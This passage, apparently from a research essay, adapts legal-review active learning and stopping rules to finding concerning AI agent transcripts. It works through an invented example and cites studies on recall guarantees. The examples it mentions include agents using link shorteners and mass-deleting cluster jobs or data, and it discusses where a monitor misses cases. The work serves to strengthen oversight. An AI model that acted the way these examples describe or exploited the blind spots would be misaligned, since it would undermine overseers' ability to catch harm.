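|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise, no link shortener | 70 | −7.3 | 0.07% |
| Office task, no link shortener | 40 | −6.6 | 0.14% |
| Office task, link shortener | 25 | −4.5 | 1.1% |

The monitor would put the hacking exercise first, but the classifier puts it last. The monitor's score is still useful for separating transcripts that are otherwise alike. It can also reflect things a list of words would miss, such as whether the user had asked for a deletion.

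With only a few cases, a classifier that uses thousands of words as features will rely on coincidences, such as a project name that appears in the first two incidents. It is safer to start with the monitor's score and a few other features, then add more as cases accumulate. The type of classifier also matters. Cormack and Grossman could not find a logistic regression set-up that worked as well with so few examples as AutoTAR's classifier, a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups.

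Evidence from legal review suggests that small classifiers can compete with language models. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzes a law firm's test of a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. The tool reached 88% recall and 29% precision, measured against an expert's verdicts on 1,000 random documents. A small classifier trained on ordinary reviewers' verdicts on 2,000 documents did about as well. Training and running it took eight seconds once the documents were in a suitable format.

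The classifier also ranked every document, so a lawyer could choose how far down to go. The language model only sorted documents into a few categories, so there were only two practical cutoffs. But the language model did better on one measure of agreement with the expert. Of the documents that either the model or the expert marked relevant, the two agreed on 42% at the stricter cutoff, compared with 36% for the classifier and 32% for the reviewers who had trained it. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) favors classifiers, as its title states.

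These results are limited evidence about agent logs. About 7.3% of the opioid documents were relevant, so a random 2,000 would contain about 146 relevant ones, more than all the cases in the invented example. The test also compared a classifier with a language model instead of combining them. Combining them makes more sense for agent logs, since the monitor can rank transcripts usefully before reviewers have found enough cases to train a classifier.

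### When the loop favors one kind of misconduct

The main objection to active learning is that it may turn up more and more of the first kind of misconduct found and rank other kinds too low to be reviewed. If the first five cases all involve link shorteners, the classifier will rank transcripts that mention them higher. The transcript of an agent that mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster may drop down the queue because it looks nothing like those cases.

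Velipasaoglu and colleagues call a related problem the missed cluster effect. They found that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection belonged to groups that the classifier had still missed after 100 rounds of active learning. They tried to fix this by choosing only from documents that contained words typical of the documents already labeled. Recall rose by an average of 5.1% in relative terms, but the smallest categories did not improve.

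That study used uncertainty sampling, and continuous active learning may be less vulnerable. *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports simulations in which continuous active learning reached high recall on each part of topics with several parts. In the 2016 round of TREC, a series of search-technology evaluations, assessors sorted the relevant documents into subfolders by subject, and the systems with high overall recall also had high recall in each subfolder. Grossman and Cormack suggest that the loop may find some types of relevant document sooner than others, but moves on to other types once those become scarce.

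They also point out that random training, too, can miss some kinds of relevant documents. Suppose a collection has a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about 10 relevant emails, but quite possibly no relevant spreadsheets. The classifier might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

This answer works well for a legal review that runs nearly to completion, but less well for agent logs. New transcripts keep arriving, so a common kind of misconduct may never become scarce, and reviewers may run out of time before the loop moves on to other kinds. Transcripts that need follow-up may also have little else in common, whereas a legal request usually concerns one subject.

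Overall recall can hide both this problem and the monitor's blind spots, so a developer should also measure recall for each kind of misconduct. If 10 of the 100 cases were deletions of data, reviewers could reach 80% recall overall while finding only one of the deletions.

Running a separate loop for each known kind should help. Each would have its own starting example, classifier and queue, so finding more link shorteners would not push deletions down. But this also divides the cases among the loops, so a classifier for deletions would have at most 10 to learn from. Using the monitor's score as a feature in every loop makes up for some of this.

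The developer then has to divide the reading among the queues. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026) describe several methods in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, and found that the choice of method can materially affect results. One method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible hit rates for each queue, draws a value at random from each range, and picks the next transcript from the queue with the highest draw. This sends most of the reading to productive queues. Suppose the link-shortener queue has yielded 10 cases in 50 transcripts, and the deletion queue none in 20. If all hit rates seemed equally likely at the start, the next transcript would come from the deletion queue about once in 60 times. Thompson sampling is efficient for finding as many cases as possible, but not for finding severe ones, so each queue also needs a guaranteed minimum share of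 the reading. Alternatively, the method could count only cases that add something new, since Huo and colleagues' framework also allows rewards for previously unseen information.

Separate loops can only look for kinds of misconduct that somebody has thought of. To find others, a developer can reserve a fixed share of reading for unfamiliar transcripts, such as those that score highly on the monitor but are unlike anything reviewers have already judged. In the invented example, reserving 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts would mean missing at most about 8 of the 80 cases of known kinds if those cases are spread evenly, and fewer if the ranking puts most of them near the top. Random transcripts help measure what the review has missed, but they are a poor use of this reserve because 1,000 of them would probably contain no cases.

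## Rules of thumb for stopping

Before a review starts, the developer should choose a stopping rule, which determines when reviewers may stop reading. The simplest rules depend only on how much reviewers have read, how many cases they have found, and how far apart those cases were. These rules need no extra reading, unlike rules based on random samples, but none of them guarantees any level of recall.

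Most of the evidence about rules of thumb for stopping comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every published study on a question. Researchers often don't say which rule they used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* covers 96 reviews in which software excluded studies that nobody had screened, and 57 of those reviews did not state a stopping rule.

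### A fixed budget

With a fixed budget, reviewers stop after a set number of transcripts or a set share of the collection. The developer knows the workload in advance, but the rule does not account for how many cases there are or how well the monitor ranks them.

In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) simulated 35,000 screenings of five sets of studies with ASReview, an active learning tool. To find every relevant study, reviewers would have had to read 2.9% of one set on average but 76.9% of another, so no single percentage would suit both as a stopping point.

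A small review budget can be enough when a single find settles the question. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, tested this on patent applications, which fail if one earlier document already describes the invention. Reading the top 100 documents led to the right decision 95.8% of the time. A version of the knee method, described below, was right 99.5% of the time but required reading 1,621 documents on average. A developer checking whether anything severe happened faces a similar question, but the search is probably harder, since half of the applications in this test had an earlier document that described the invention.

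*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) explains a rule from legal review that comes close to a fixed budget. Reviewers stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found. The number 2,399 comes from a sample-size calculation that had a different purpose. In the invented example, the monitor's top 10,000 transcripts contain 80 of the 100 cases. If those 80 are spread evenly, this rule would stop the review after about 2,420 transcripts, with only 19 of the 100 cases found.

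### A run without finds

Reviewers can also stop after reading a set number of transcripts in a row without finding a case, or after one or more batches with few cases. Both rules assume that cases keep getting scarcer as the review goes on, so that a long gap means few are left.

The right number of irrelevant records to see in a row before stopping varies a lot. In Kempny and colleagues' simulations, the longest gap between two relevant studies averaged 2% of the records in one set and 31% in another. They also cite a team that had 35,353 records to screen, stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row, and later found more relevant studies among those it had skipped.

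A gap between finds can also be temporary. In *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) often saw relevant records stop appearing and then start again. They suspect that the ranking model had run out of one cluster of relevant records and had not yet reached the next. In agent logs, reviewers who stop at such a gap might see the last link-shortener case but miss the deletions that come next.

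Stopping thresholds from other fields can be far too high for agent logs. Yang and colleagues describe an industry convention of stopping when at most 20 documents in a batch of 200 are relevant. Under this rule, reviewers in the invented example would stop after the first batch, because even the top 10,000 transcripts contain only one case per 125.

Suppose the developer instead lets reviewers stop after 1,000 transcripts without a find. They will very probably get through the top 10,000, because the chance of a gap that long there is only about 2%. In the next 40,000, only one transcript in about 2,667 is concerning. There is a 68% chance that the first 1,000 of these contain no concerning transcripts and the reviewers stop at about 11,000. On average, they would read about 1,200 transcripts in this part and find fewer than one of its 15 concerning ones.

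Recall would be about 80%, which may be acceptable, but the reviewers wouldn't know the figure, because they would most likely have seen the same 1,000 harmless transcripts if no cases had been left. To have a 95% chance of finding all 15 cases, they would need to keep reading through gaps of up to about 13,000 transcripts, or 1,300 hours, without a find.

Some teams combine several rules. *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks from AI, aimed to follow the rules in Boetje and van de Schoot's *The SAFE procedure* (2024). Screening would stop only once the team had found all the key papers, screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records, screened more than 10% of the collection, and seen no relevant record in the last 50. For agent logs, the last condition would be weak evidence that few cases remain, since 50 transcripts from the monitor's top 10,000 have about a 67%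 chance of containing no cases. The 10% minimum would determine when to stop and would require reading 100,000 transcripts.

### The knee method

In the knee method, reviewers find the bend in the gain curve and stop when the curve is much flatter after the bend than before it. Cormack and Grossman set out the method in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016).

Suppose reviewers have read s transcripts, and let Rel(x) be the number of cases in the first x. The software draws a straight line from the start of the curve to its current end. The knee, i, is the point on the curve farthest from that line. The slope ratio is:

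ρ = [Rel(i) / i] ÷ [(Rel(s) − Rel(i) + 1) / (s − i)]

The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when there are no finds after the knee. Reviewers stop once they have read at least 1,000 documents and ρ is at least 156 − min(Rel(s), 150). The threshold falls from 146 after 10 finds to 6 after 150, because a bend based on only a few finds could easily be due to chance.

Cormack and Grossman wanted the method to reach 70% recall at least 95% of the time. They tested it on 555 search topics in eight collections. It reached 70% recall on 93% of topics in one collection and on 98% to 100% of topics in each of the other seven.

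Some of these topics were as sparse as agent logs. One group had between 12 and 610 relevant articles per topic in a collection of 804,414, and the method found 99% of them on average after 3,857 articles. Another group, with 21 to 349 relevant articles per topic in the same collection, needed 153,638 articles on average. Search systems had always performed poorly on this second group. The result for the first group may overstate how well the method works, because the people who labeled that group had found relevant articles with a method similar to continuous active learning, so any articles that such methods tend to miss would not count against it.

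The invented example looks more like the harder group. The knee is at 10,000 transcripts, where the slope is 80/10,000 = 0.008. After 95 finds, the threshold is 156 − 95 = 61. The slope ratio only reaches 61 at about 132,000 transcripts, since 0.008 × 122,000 ÷ 16 = 61. Reviewers would therefore work for 13,200 hours before stopping, although they had reached 95% recall after 5,000 hours. If the developer used a threshold of 6 throughout, they could stop after reviewing 750 transcripts past the knee without a find. The stopping point depends heavily on the threshold, and Cormack and Grossman tuned theirs on documents that lawyers had reviewed.

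They also proposed a more cautious variant called the budget method. Reviewers can stop once the slope ratio is at least 6 and they have read at least 10C/Rel(s) documents, where C is the size of the collection. A random search would need to read about that many documents to find ten relevant ones if the collection contained only the relevant documents already found. Reviewers may also stop after reading 75% of the collection. The variant reached 70% recall on at least 97% of topics in every collection, but in one collection it needed 43,896 documents on average, compared with 5,244 for the knee method. In the invented example, it would stop the review at about 105,000 transcripts.

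### Quant and QuantCI

The knee method is designed for one recall target. Yang and colleagues wanted a rule that works for any target, so they used the classifier's own probabilities to estimate recall. If the classifier gives each of 1,000 unread documents a 2% probability of being relevant, about 20 of them should be. Their rule, Quant, adds up these probabilities p:

estimated recall = (sum of p over the documents read) ÷ (sum of p over all documents)

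Reviewers stop when the estimate reaches the target. In practice, using the classifier's estimate of how many relevant documents they had already found worked better than using the actual count. If all the probabilities are twice as high as they should be, for example, the error cancels out.

QuantCI is more cautious. It waits until the estimate minus two standard deviations reaches the target. Let R be the sum of p over the documents read and T the sum over all documents. Let V_R and V_U be the sums of p(1 − p) over the read and unread documents. The squared standard deviation is then approximately:

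V_R / T² + R²(V_R + V_U) / T⁴

Yang and colleagues tested the rules on 45 categories of news articles, with ten simulated reviews of each. They measured how far recall was above or below the target, because a rule that never stops would always reach it. They also compared the amount of reading with the amount required when stopping at the ideal point, counting any reading still needed when a rule stopped too early. In the table, the typical error is the square root of their mean squared error, in percentage points.

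| Rule | Typical error, 70% target | Typical error, 90% target | Cost ÷ ideal, 70% target | Cost ÷ ideal, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch with at most 10% relevant | 50 | 63 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| Knee | 18 | 17 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Budget method | 18 | 14 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Quant | 27 | 22 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| QuantCI | 21 | 14 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The new rules did no better overall than the knee method at these high targets. They did better at targets of 50% and below, where the knee method has reviewers read far too much. Quant tended to stop too late on easy categories, where many unread documents looked relevant, and too early on hard ones, where most looked irrelevant. Stopping too early on hard categories is the more worrying error for agent logs, because cases the classifier can't recognize add almost nothing to the estimate of how many relevant cases remain.

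When cases are rare, small errors in the monitor's scores can greatly change the estimate of how many remain. Suppose reviewers have read the top 10,000 transcripts in the invented example, and the developer treats the scores as percentage probabilities. The other 990,000 transcripts contain 20 cases, so their average probability should be about 0.002%. If the monitor scores only in whole numbers from 0 to 100, the lowest score above 0 is 1%. The estimate is therefore 9,900 remaining cases if every unread transcript scores 1, and none if every one scores 0. Checking such small probabilities would require human verdicts on hundreds of thousands of low-ranked transcripts, which is the reading the developer hoped to avoid.

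QuantCI could work poorly even with perfectly accurate probabilities. If the monitor correctly gave each of its top 10,000 transcripts a probability of 0.8%, and the rest even less, the standard deviation would stay large throughout the review. After all million transcripts, the estimated recall would be 100% but the lower limit would be only 72%, so reviewers with an 80% target could never stop early. A classifier trained on the reviewers' verdicts would do better, because it can give the transcripts they have read probabilities close to 0 or 1. If those probabilities were all exactly 0 or 1, reviewers could stop at an estimated recall of about 87%.

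### Fitting a falling rate of finds

Another way to estimate the remaining cases is to extend the gain curve. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, treat finds as random events that become rarer further down the ranking. Their method has four steps:

1. Reviewers read the top 2.5% of the ranking.
2. If there are enough finds, the software fits a falling curve to the rate of finds so far. If there are too few, or the curve fits badly, reviewers read another 2.5% and try again.
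3. The area under the rest of the curve gives the expected number of remaining cases. The software assumes that the true number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, and takes an upper limit at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%.
4. Reviewers stop if their finds are at least the recall target times the estimated total, which is the finds plus this upper limit. Otherwise they read another 2.5% and repeat.

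The estimated number of remaining cases depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose reviewers in the invented example have read 50,000 transcripts and found 80 cases in the first 10,000 and 15 in the next 40,000. An exponential curve, a·e^(−bx), and a power law, a·x^(−b), can both match these counts, but the exponential curve predicts 0.01 remaining cases and the power law predicts 36. The true number is 5. With a 90% target, reviewers would stop if they used the exponential curve and continue if they used the power law.

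Stevenson and Bin-Hezam preferred a hyperbolic curve that petroleum engineers use to predict the output of declining oil wells. The table compares this curve with the power law at a 90% recall target. The last two rows use rankings of varying quality from research competitions, while the others use rankings from one strong active learning system.

| Collection | Hyperbolic: met target | Hyperbolic: share read | Power law: met target | Power law: share read |
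|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, 2017 | 90% | 15% | 100% | 28% |
| Medical reviews, 2018 | 83% | 14% | 100% | 29% |
| Medical reviews, 2019 | 97% | 21% | 100% | 28% |
| Jeb Bush's emails | 100% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| Enron emails (two topics) | 50% | 4% | 100% | 43% |
| 2017 reviews, 29 other rankings | 35% | 31% | 84% | 69% |
| 2018 reviews, 11 other rankings | 25% | 23% | 76% | 68% |

Lowering the target to 80% made little difference with the strong rankings. The hyperbolic curve failed when long stretches of irrelevant documents came before the last relevant ones, and reviewers of agent logs should expect the same pattern. The confidence level gives little protection against this because the Poisson limit allows for random variation around the fitted curve, but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. On the 2017 reviews, lowering the confidence level from 80% to 20% reduced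 the share of topics that met the 90% target only from 90% to 87%.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Repke and colleagues compared 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of records, mostly from systematic reviews. They tried many settings for each method and reported results across all of them, because a reviewer can't know in advance which will work best.

| Rule | Runs that missed an 80% target | Mean recall | Recall in the middle 80% of runs |
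|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed run without finds | No target | 34% | 0–100% |
| Few finds in recent records | No target | 76% | 16–100% |
| Knee (modified) | No target | 90% | 36–100% |
| QuantCI | 3% | 96% | 90–100% |
| Point process | 58% | 52% | 2–100% |

The point-process method did much worse than in the 2023 tests, perhaps because the rankings and settings differed. QuantCI did well on recall but often saved little work. In about 40% of runs across all targets, reviewers read more than 95% of the records that remained after the ideal stopping point. Quant's results are hard to interpret because Repke and colleagues write that it stopped far too late or never, but their table shows it missing an 80% target in 91% of runs.

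Newer rules learn when to stop from completed reviews. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) describes one that handles several recall targets and compared well with older rules on six collections. When Fletcher and Stevenson tested it on systematic reviews, reviewers using it would have found every relevant study but read more than with any other rule. A fixed budget gave the best balance of benefits and drawbacks in one of their settings, where reviewers were willing to act on weak evidence. A developer would also need fully reviewed sets of agent logs to train a learned rule.

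Repke and colleagues excluded collections in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant. That cutoff is a hundred times the prevalence in the invented example. Even on the easier collections they kept, only one method always met its target. It uses a statistical test, and one of the researchers had helped devise it.

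## Stopping rules that guarantee recall

A stopping rule guarantees recall if reviewers who follow it reach the target recall with at least a stated probability, such as 95%, no matter how badly the monitor ranks the transcripts. With a weak monitor, reviewers have to read more before they can stop, but the chance of missing the target stays at 5% or less. Most rules of thumb lack this guarantee, so a poor ranking can lower recall without anyone noticing.

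*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that researchers who stop a full systematic review early should be able to say how confident they are of having reached a given recall. The rules in this section let them do so. They work well when relevant documents are common, but they require a great deal of human review when cases are as rare as they are in agent logs.

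### Where the guarantee comes from

The 95% describes how the rule performs over many reviews, not the result of any single one. A developer who used the rule on many collections, with a new random sample each time, would reach the target in at least 95% of them but would not know which ones had fallen short.

The random sample is essential. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that verdicts on the documents selected for review cannot, by themselves, put an upper bound on how many relevant ones the review has missed. Two collections could match exactly in the transcripts people read, while the unread transcripts are all harmless in one and all concerning in the other. A rule that uses only the reviewers' verdicts must give the same answer for both.

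The second collection is absurd, but a milder version is quite possible. The unread transcripts could include 20 cases of a kind that the monitor always scores low. To rule that out, a developer must either assume something about the ranking or have people read some transcripts that were not selected by ranking.

### The target method

Cormack and Grossman proposed the target method alongside the knee method, as a version with a proof. It has three steps:

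1. Reviewers read documents at random until they have found 10 relevant ones. These are the target set.
2. Reviewers then work through the ranking, which must not use any information about the target set.
3. They stop when the ranked review has reached all 10.

To see why this works, number all the cases in the order in which the ranked review reaches them. If the review stops with recall below 70%, all 10 target cases must be among the first 70% of cases. Each randomly chosen case has at most a 70% chance of being in that group, so the chance that all 10 are is at most:

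0.7^10 = 0.028, or 2.8%

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the ranking. A bad monitor moves the cases further down the queue, but the 10 target cases are still a random selection from the numbered list. Cormack and Grossman used a rougher approximation and claimed only 95% reliability.

The ranking must be independent of the target set, which is inconvenient when cases are rare. A developer that has just found 10 real cases would like to train its classifier on them. But if those 10 are also the target set, the classifier would rank them, and others like them, unusually high. Reviewers would reach all 10 too soon and stop before reading other kinds of case.

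In the same tests as the knee method, it reached 70% recall on 96% to 100% of topics in seven of the eight collections, but 89% in the eighth. This may be because the eighth collection included topics with as few as 4 relevant documents, and the proof covers only topics with more than 10.

The random search must review a number of documents equal to about 10 divided by the prevalence, which is 1,000 at a prevalence of 1% and about 100,000 in the invented example. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the effort can be disproportionate when relevant documents are few. On the sparse news topics, the target method needed 133,788 articles on average, compared with 3,857 for the knee method.

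### Quantile rules

The target method uses a fixed recall target and sample size. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) generalizes the method to any recall target, sample size and confidence level. The paper treats the stopping point as a quantile, the place in the reading order by which reviewers have found a given share of all cases.

Their main rule is the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound, or QBCB. The developer draws r random cases and stops when the ranked review has reached j of them. If it stops with recall below the target t, at least j of the r sampled cases must be among the first t of all cases. The developer therefore picks the smallest j for which this is unlikely:

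sum from k = j to r of C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≤ 0.05

Here C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from r. If the ranked review has to reach every sampled case, j equals r and the sum is t^r. For an 80% target, 0.8^13 is 0.055, slightly above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence, and 0.8^14 is 0.044. So 95% confidence in 80% recall requires at least 14 sampled cases.

With a larger sample, the review can stop before it reaches every sampled case. It may leave out one of 22, two of 30, or 23 of 158. The rule is also less fragile, because the team no longer has to read to the end if a reviewer overlooks one sampled case.

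The target method is the special case where r and j are both 10. Lewis and colleagues point out that 9 cases would be enough for its 70% recall target, and that 10 give 95% confidence in recall of slightly more than 74%.

In the invented example, finding 14 cases at random requires reading about 140,000 transcripts, which takes about 14,000 hours. That is a year of work for about seven people before the ranked review starts. A better monitor would not shorten this stage. Even if a perfect monitor ranked all 100 cases first, the developer would still have to read about 140,000 random transcripts to prove that the first 100 were enough.

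Lower standards reduce the amount of review needed. If the developer accepted 80% confidence in 80% recall, 8 sampled cases would be enough, because 0.8^8 is about 0.17. Finding those 8 would still mean reviewing about 80,000 transcripts.

### Overshoot and the size of the sample

A stopping rule that rarely falls short of its recall target will usually exceed it. A random sample of r cases divides the full list of cases into r + 1 gaps that are equal on average, so expected recall when the review reaches the jth sampled case is about j/(r + 1). If the review must reach all 14 sampled cases, expected recall is 14/15, or 93%. If it must reach 135 of 158, expected recall is 135/159, or 85%.

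Finding more cases than the target requires adds to the cost of a review, because the last few cases are usually the most expensive to find. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample often lowers the total cost by reducing this overshoot. They simulated reviews of nine news categories with an 80% recall target and drew 100 random samples of each size. For one category, the most expensive review with a 14-article sample cost 14 times as much as the most expensive one with a 30-article sample.

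The exception was articles about Algeria, a rare category that made up 0.24% of the collection, where the smallest sample required the least total review. Reviewers had to read about 410 irrelevant articles for each relevant one they found by random sampling, so a larger sample added a lot of review. The ranking also placed every relevant article within the first 6,400 documents, which limited how much extra review overshoot could cause.

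Cases in agent logs are even rarer, but a weak monitor's ranking is much worse. The table below applies the rule to the invented example with an 80% target and 95% confidence. As before, cases are spread evenly within each of the monitor's top 10,000 transcripts (80 cases), the next 40,000 (15) and the last 950,000 (5). The table counts a transcript twice if both the random and the ranked review include it, as Lewis and colleagues do.

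| Sampled cases | Stop after reaching | Random reading | Chance of going past 50,000 in the ranking | Average ranked reading | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 140,000 | 54% | 320,000 | 460,000 |
| 21 | 21 | 210,000 | 70% | 430,000 | 640,000 |
| 22 | 21 | 220,000 | 30% | 150,000 | 370,000 |
| 30 | 28 | 300,000 | 16% | 80,000 | 380,000 |

With 14 sampled cases, there is a 54% chance that at least one is among the five lowest-ranked cases. If so, reviewers have to read far into the last 950,000 transcripts to reach it. Sampling 22 cases takes another 8,000 hours but saves about 17,000 hours of ranked reading. Stopping at 21 would be a mistake, because the review would still have to reach every sampled case. Lewis and colleagues found that 21 was worse than 14 for most categories, while 22 was better.

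Even the best option in the table takes about 37,000 hours. Reviewers reach 80% recall after only 1,000 hours of ranked reading, and the rest of the time goes into proving that they have reached it. Fletcher and Stevenson criticize rules of this type for providing statistical certification without accounting for the work it requires.

The guarantee also covers only overall recall. A developer that wanted the same guarantee for data deletions alone would need to find 14 of them by reading transcripts at random. If the million transcripts contained only 10, it would read them all without finding enough.

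It also applies only to the collection the sample came from, so each month's new transcripts would need their own random search. Lewis and colleagues list growing collections as a problem for future work.

### Checking until the answer is good

Many legal teams estimate recall after every batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that this rule stops too early on average. Suppose a developer has a random sample of 10 cases and a recall target of 80%. The developer stops when the ranked review reaches the eighth sampled case, because 8/10 is 80%. Expected recall at that point is 8/11, or 73%, and there is a 68% chance that true recall is below 80%. This happens because the estimate jumps each time the review reaches a sampled case, and the rule always stops right after a jump.

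If the developer only wants to reach its target on average, it can fix this with Lewis and colleagues' Quantile Point Estimate Threshold rule, which never needs more than one extra sampled case. Review would continue until the ninth case is found, which raises expected recall to 82%, but the rule gives no 95% guarantee.

Using a confidence interval instead of a single estimate doesn't solve the problem if the developer draws a new random sample at every check. A test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing when recall is too low. If the developer runs ten independent tests before recall is high enough, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The developer stops at the first pass, so it never runs the later tests that might have contradicted that result.

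Lewis and colleagues describe a common version of this mistake. A team reviews until it finds few relevant documents, then samples the unread ones. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the team stops. Otherwise, it adds the sample to the training data, continues the review and later takes another sample.

The QBCB rule avoids this problem because the developer chooses r and j before the ranked review starts. Reviewers can check their progress after every transcript without changing the stopping point. An exact one-sided confidence interval from the same fixed sample also avoids it, since the interval first meets the target when the review reaches the jth case. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer draws more cases whenever the result is disappointing.

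According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a developer that needs several tests can use the sample from a failed test to improve the search, but it then needs fresh verdicts for the next test. Keeping the individual verdicts secret does not remove this need, because just knowing that the test failed can influence the next search.

Even if each test uses a fresh sample, repeated testing gives more chances to pass by luck. One solution is to divide the permitted error among the tests in advance. With ten planned tests and a total error of 5%, each test is allowed 0.5%. A sample that contains no cases then has to be about 1.8 times as large to pass as it would in a single test at 5%.

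Another solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that all of them are correct at once with 95% probability. The developer can then check as often as it likes and stop at any time. Lewis, Gray and Noel (2023) introduced this method to legal review in *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*.

### Estimating the total number of cases

Reviewers can also estimate the total number of cases from a random sample and stop once they have found the target share of that estimate, but this ignores sampling error. Suppose the developer in the invented example has an 80% target. It reads 100,000 random transcripts, a tenth of the collection, and multiplies the number of cases it finds by 10. It should find about 10. If it finds 7, it will estimate a total of 70 and stop after 56 cases, at 56% recall. If it finds 13, it will estimate 130 and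 keep looking for 104 cases when only 100 exist. Overall, it would stop too early about 45% of the time and read the whole collection about 20% of the time.

In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) calculated similar odds for 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. With a sample of 1,000 and a 95% recall target, the approach both saved work and met the target only 23% of the time.

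The random sample is also wasteful, because most of it comes from parts of the ranking where cases are scarce. Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, instead draw random documents mainly from the top of the ranking. These draws serve both to find relevant documents and to estimate the total:

1. The software ranks all N documents and gives each one a probability of selection proportional to log(N/rank).
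2. It draws a batch using those probabilities, and reviewers judge the documents in it.
3. The classifier retrains on the verdicts and produces a new ranking, which changes the probabilities for the next batch.
4. The software estimates the total number of relevant documents and decides whether to stop.

The estimate corrects for the uneven probabilities. If a document had a probability π of entering the sample at some point in the review, it counts as 1/π documents when reviewers find it relevant. For example, a relevant document with a one in four chance of selection counts as four, to make up for three similar ones that the sample probably missed. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

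estimated total = sum of 1/π over the relevant documents in the sample

It is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Each relevant document contributes 1/π with probability π and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is 1.

Reaching a recall target on average is much weaker than guaranteeing it. In tests on three sets of medical reviews with an 80% target, average recall was 78% to 79%, but only 37% to 47% of individual reviews reached the target. With a 90% target, 39% to 60% did. These results are for the more cautious version of the method, which adds a standard deviation to the estimated total before deciding whether to stop.

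Li and Kanoulas found that the method tended to underestimate the total at these targets, which they attribute to low prevalence. To see why in the invented example, suppose the software makes 50,000 draws from the monitor's ranking without changing the ranking. A case at rank 500,000 has about a 3.4% chance of selection, so it would add 29 to the estimate if reviewers found it. But the draws have less than a one in five chance of including any of the five lowest-ranked cases, so the estimate usually includes nothing for them and occasionally includes far too much.

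This method of choosing documents also doesn't favor the top-ranked transcripts enough when the target is so rare. Only about 6% of the draws would come from the top 10,000 transcripts, where 80 of the cases are, and 80% would come from the last 950,000. In a test on Jeb Bush's emails, where an average of 0.35% were relevant, 91% of topics reached the 80% target, but reviewers had to read about three quarters of the collection. This was partly because Li and Kanoulas split the emails into groups of 1,000 and trained a separate ranking for each, to reduce the large amount of memory the calculation needed.

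### The hypergeometric test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's own method tests directly whether the review could still be below its target. Reviewers first read in ranked order, then switch to random draws from the unread documents. Suppose they found a cases in the ranked part and k more in n random draws. If recall is still below the target t, there must be more than (a + k)/t cases in total. The number of cases that were unread when the random draws began must then be at least:

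K = (a + k)/t − a + 1, rounded down

The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, gives the chance of finding k or fewer cases if K cases were unread. Reviewers can stop once this chance falls below 5%.

Suppose reviewers in the invented example have read the top 50,000 transcripts and found 95 cases. If recall were below 80%, at least 24 cases would be among the other 950,000. The chance that n random draws would miss all 24 is about (1 − n/950,000)^24, which falls to 5% at about 111,000 draws. If those draws found no cases, the review could stop after 161,000 transcripts, or 16,100 hours. This is less than half the review time of the best quantile rule in the table, because the test also uses the 95 cases the ranked review found.

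There is a 54% chance that the first 111,000 draws contain none of the five remaining cases. If they contain one, reviewers need about 161,000 draws in total.

Starting the random draws earlier would be worse. After the top 10,000 transcripts, recall is exactly 80%, with 20 cases unread. To confirm 80% recall, the test would have to rule out 21 unread cases, and random draws can hardly distinguish 20 from 21. Reviewers therefore have to go well past their target recall before they can show that they have reached it.

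Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated the test on 21 sets of studies, with a 95% recall target and 95% confidence. It missed the target in 3.29% of runs and saved an average of 15% of the reading. It saved little when relevant studies were rare. In one set, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant studies and had 5,029 left to read. To show they had reached 95% recall, they had to rule out three or more relevant studies among the rest, which would take reading about 3,200 at random without finding a relevant one.

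The test also has a repeated-testing problem, because reviewers check the result after every draw. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not deal with this formally, but when they simulated reviews that began random draws below the target recall, about 5% stopped too early, which matches the intended error rate. A developer that wants a strict guarantee can fix the number of draws in advance and test only once.

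A second version of the test skips the random draws and instead treats the latest stretch of the ranked review as a random sample, trying every possible starting point for that stretch. This missed the target in 0.95% of runs and saved 17% of the reading. The test should be conservative as long as the documents the software picks are at least as likely to be relevant as the ones it leaves unread. A weak monitor can violate that assumption if it scores one kind of misconduct lower than ordinary work.

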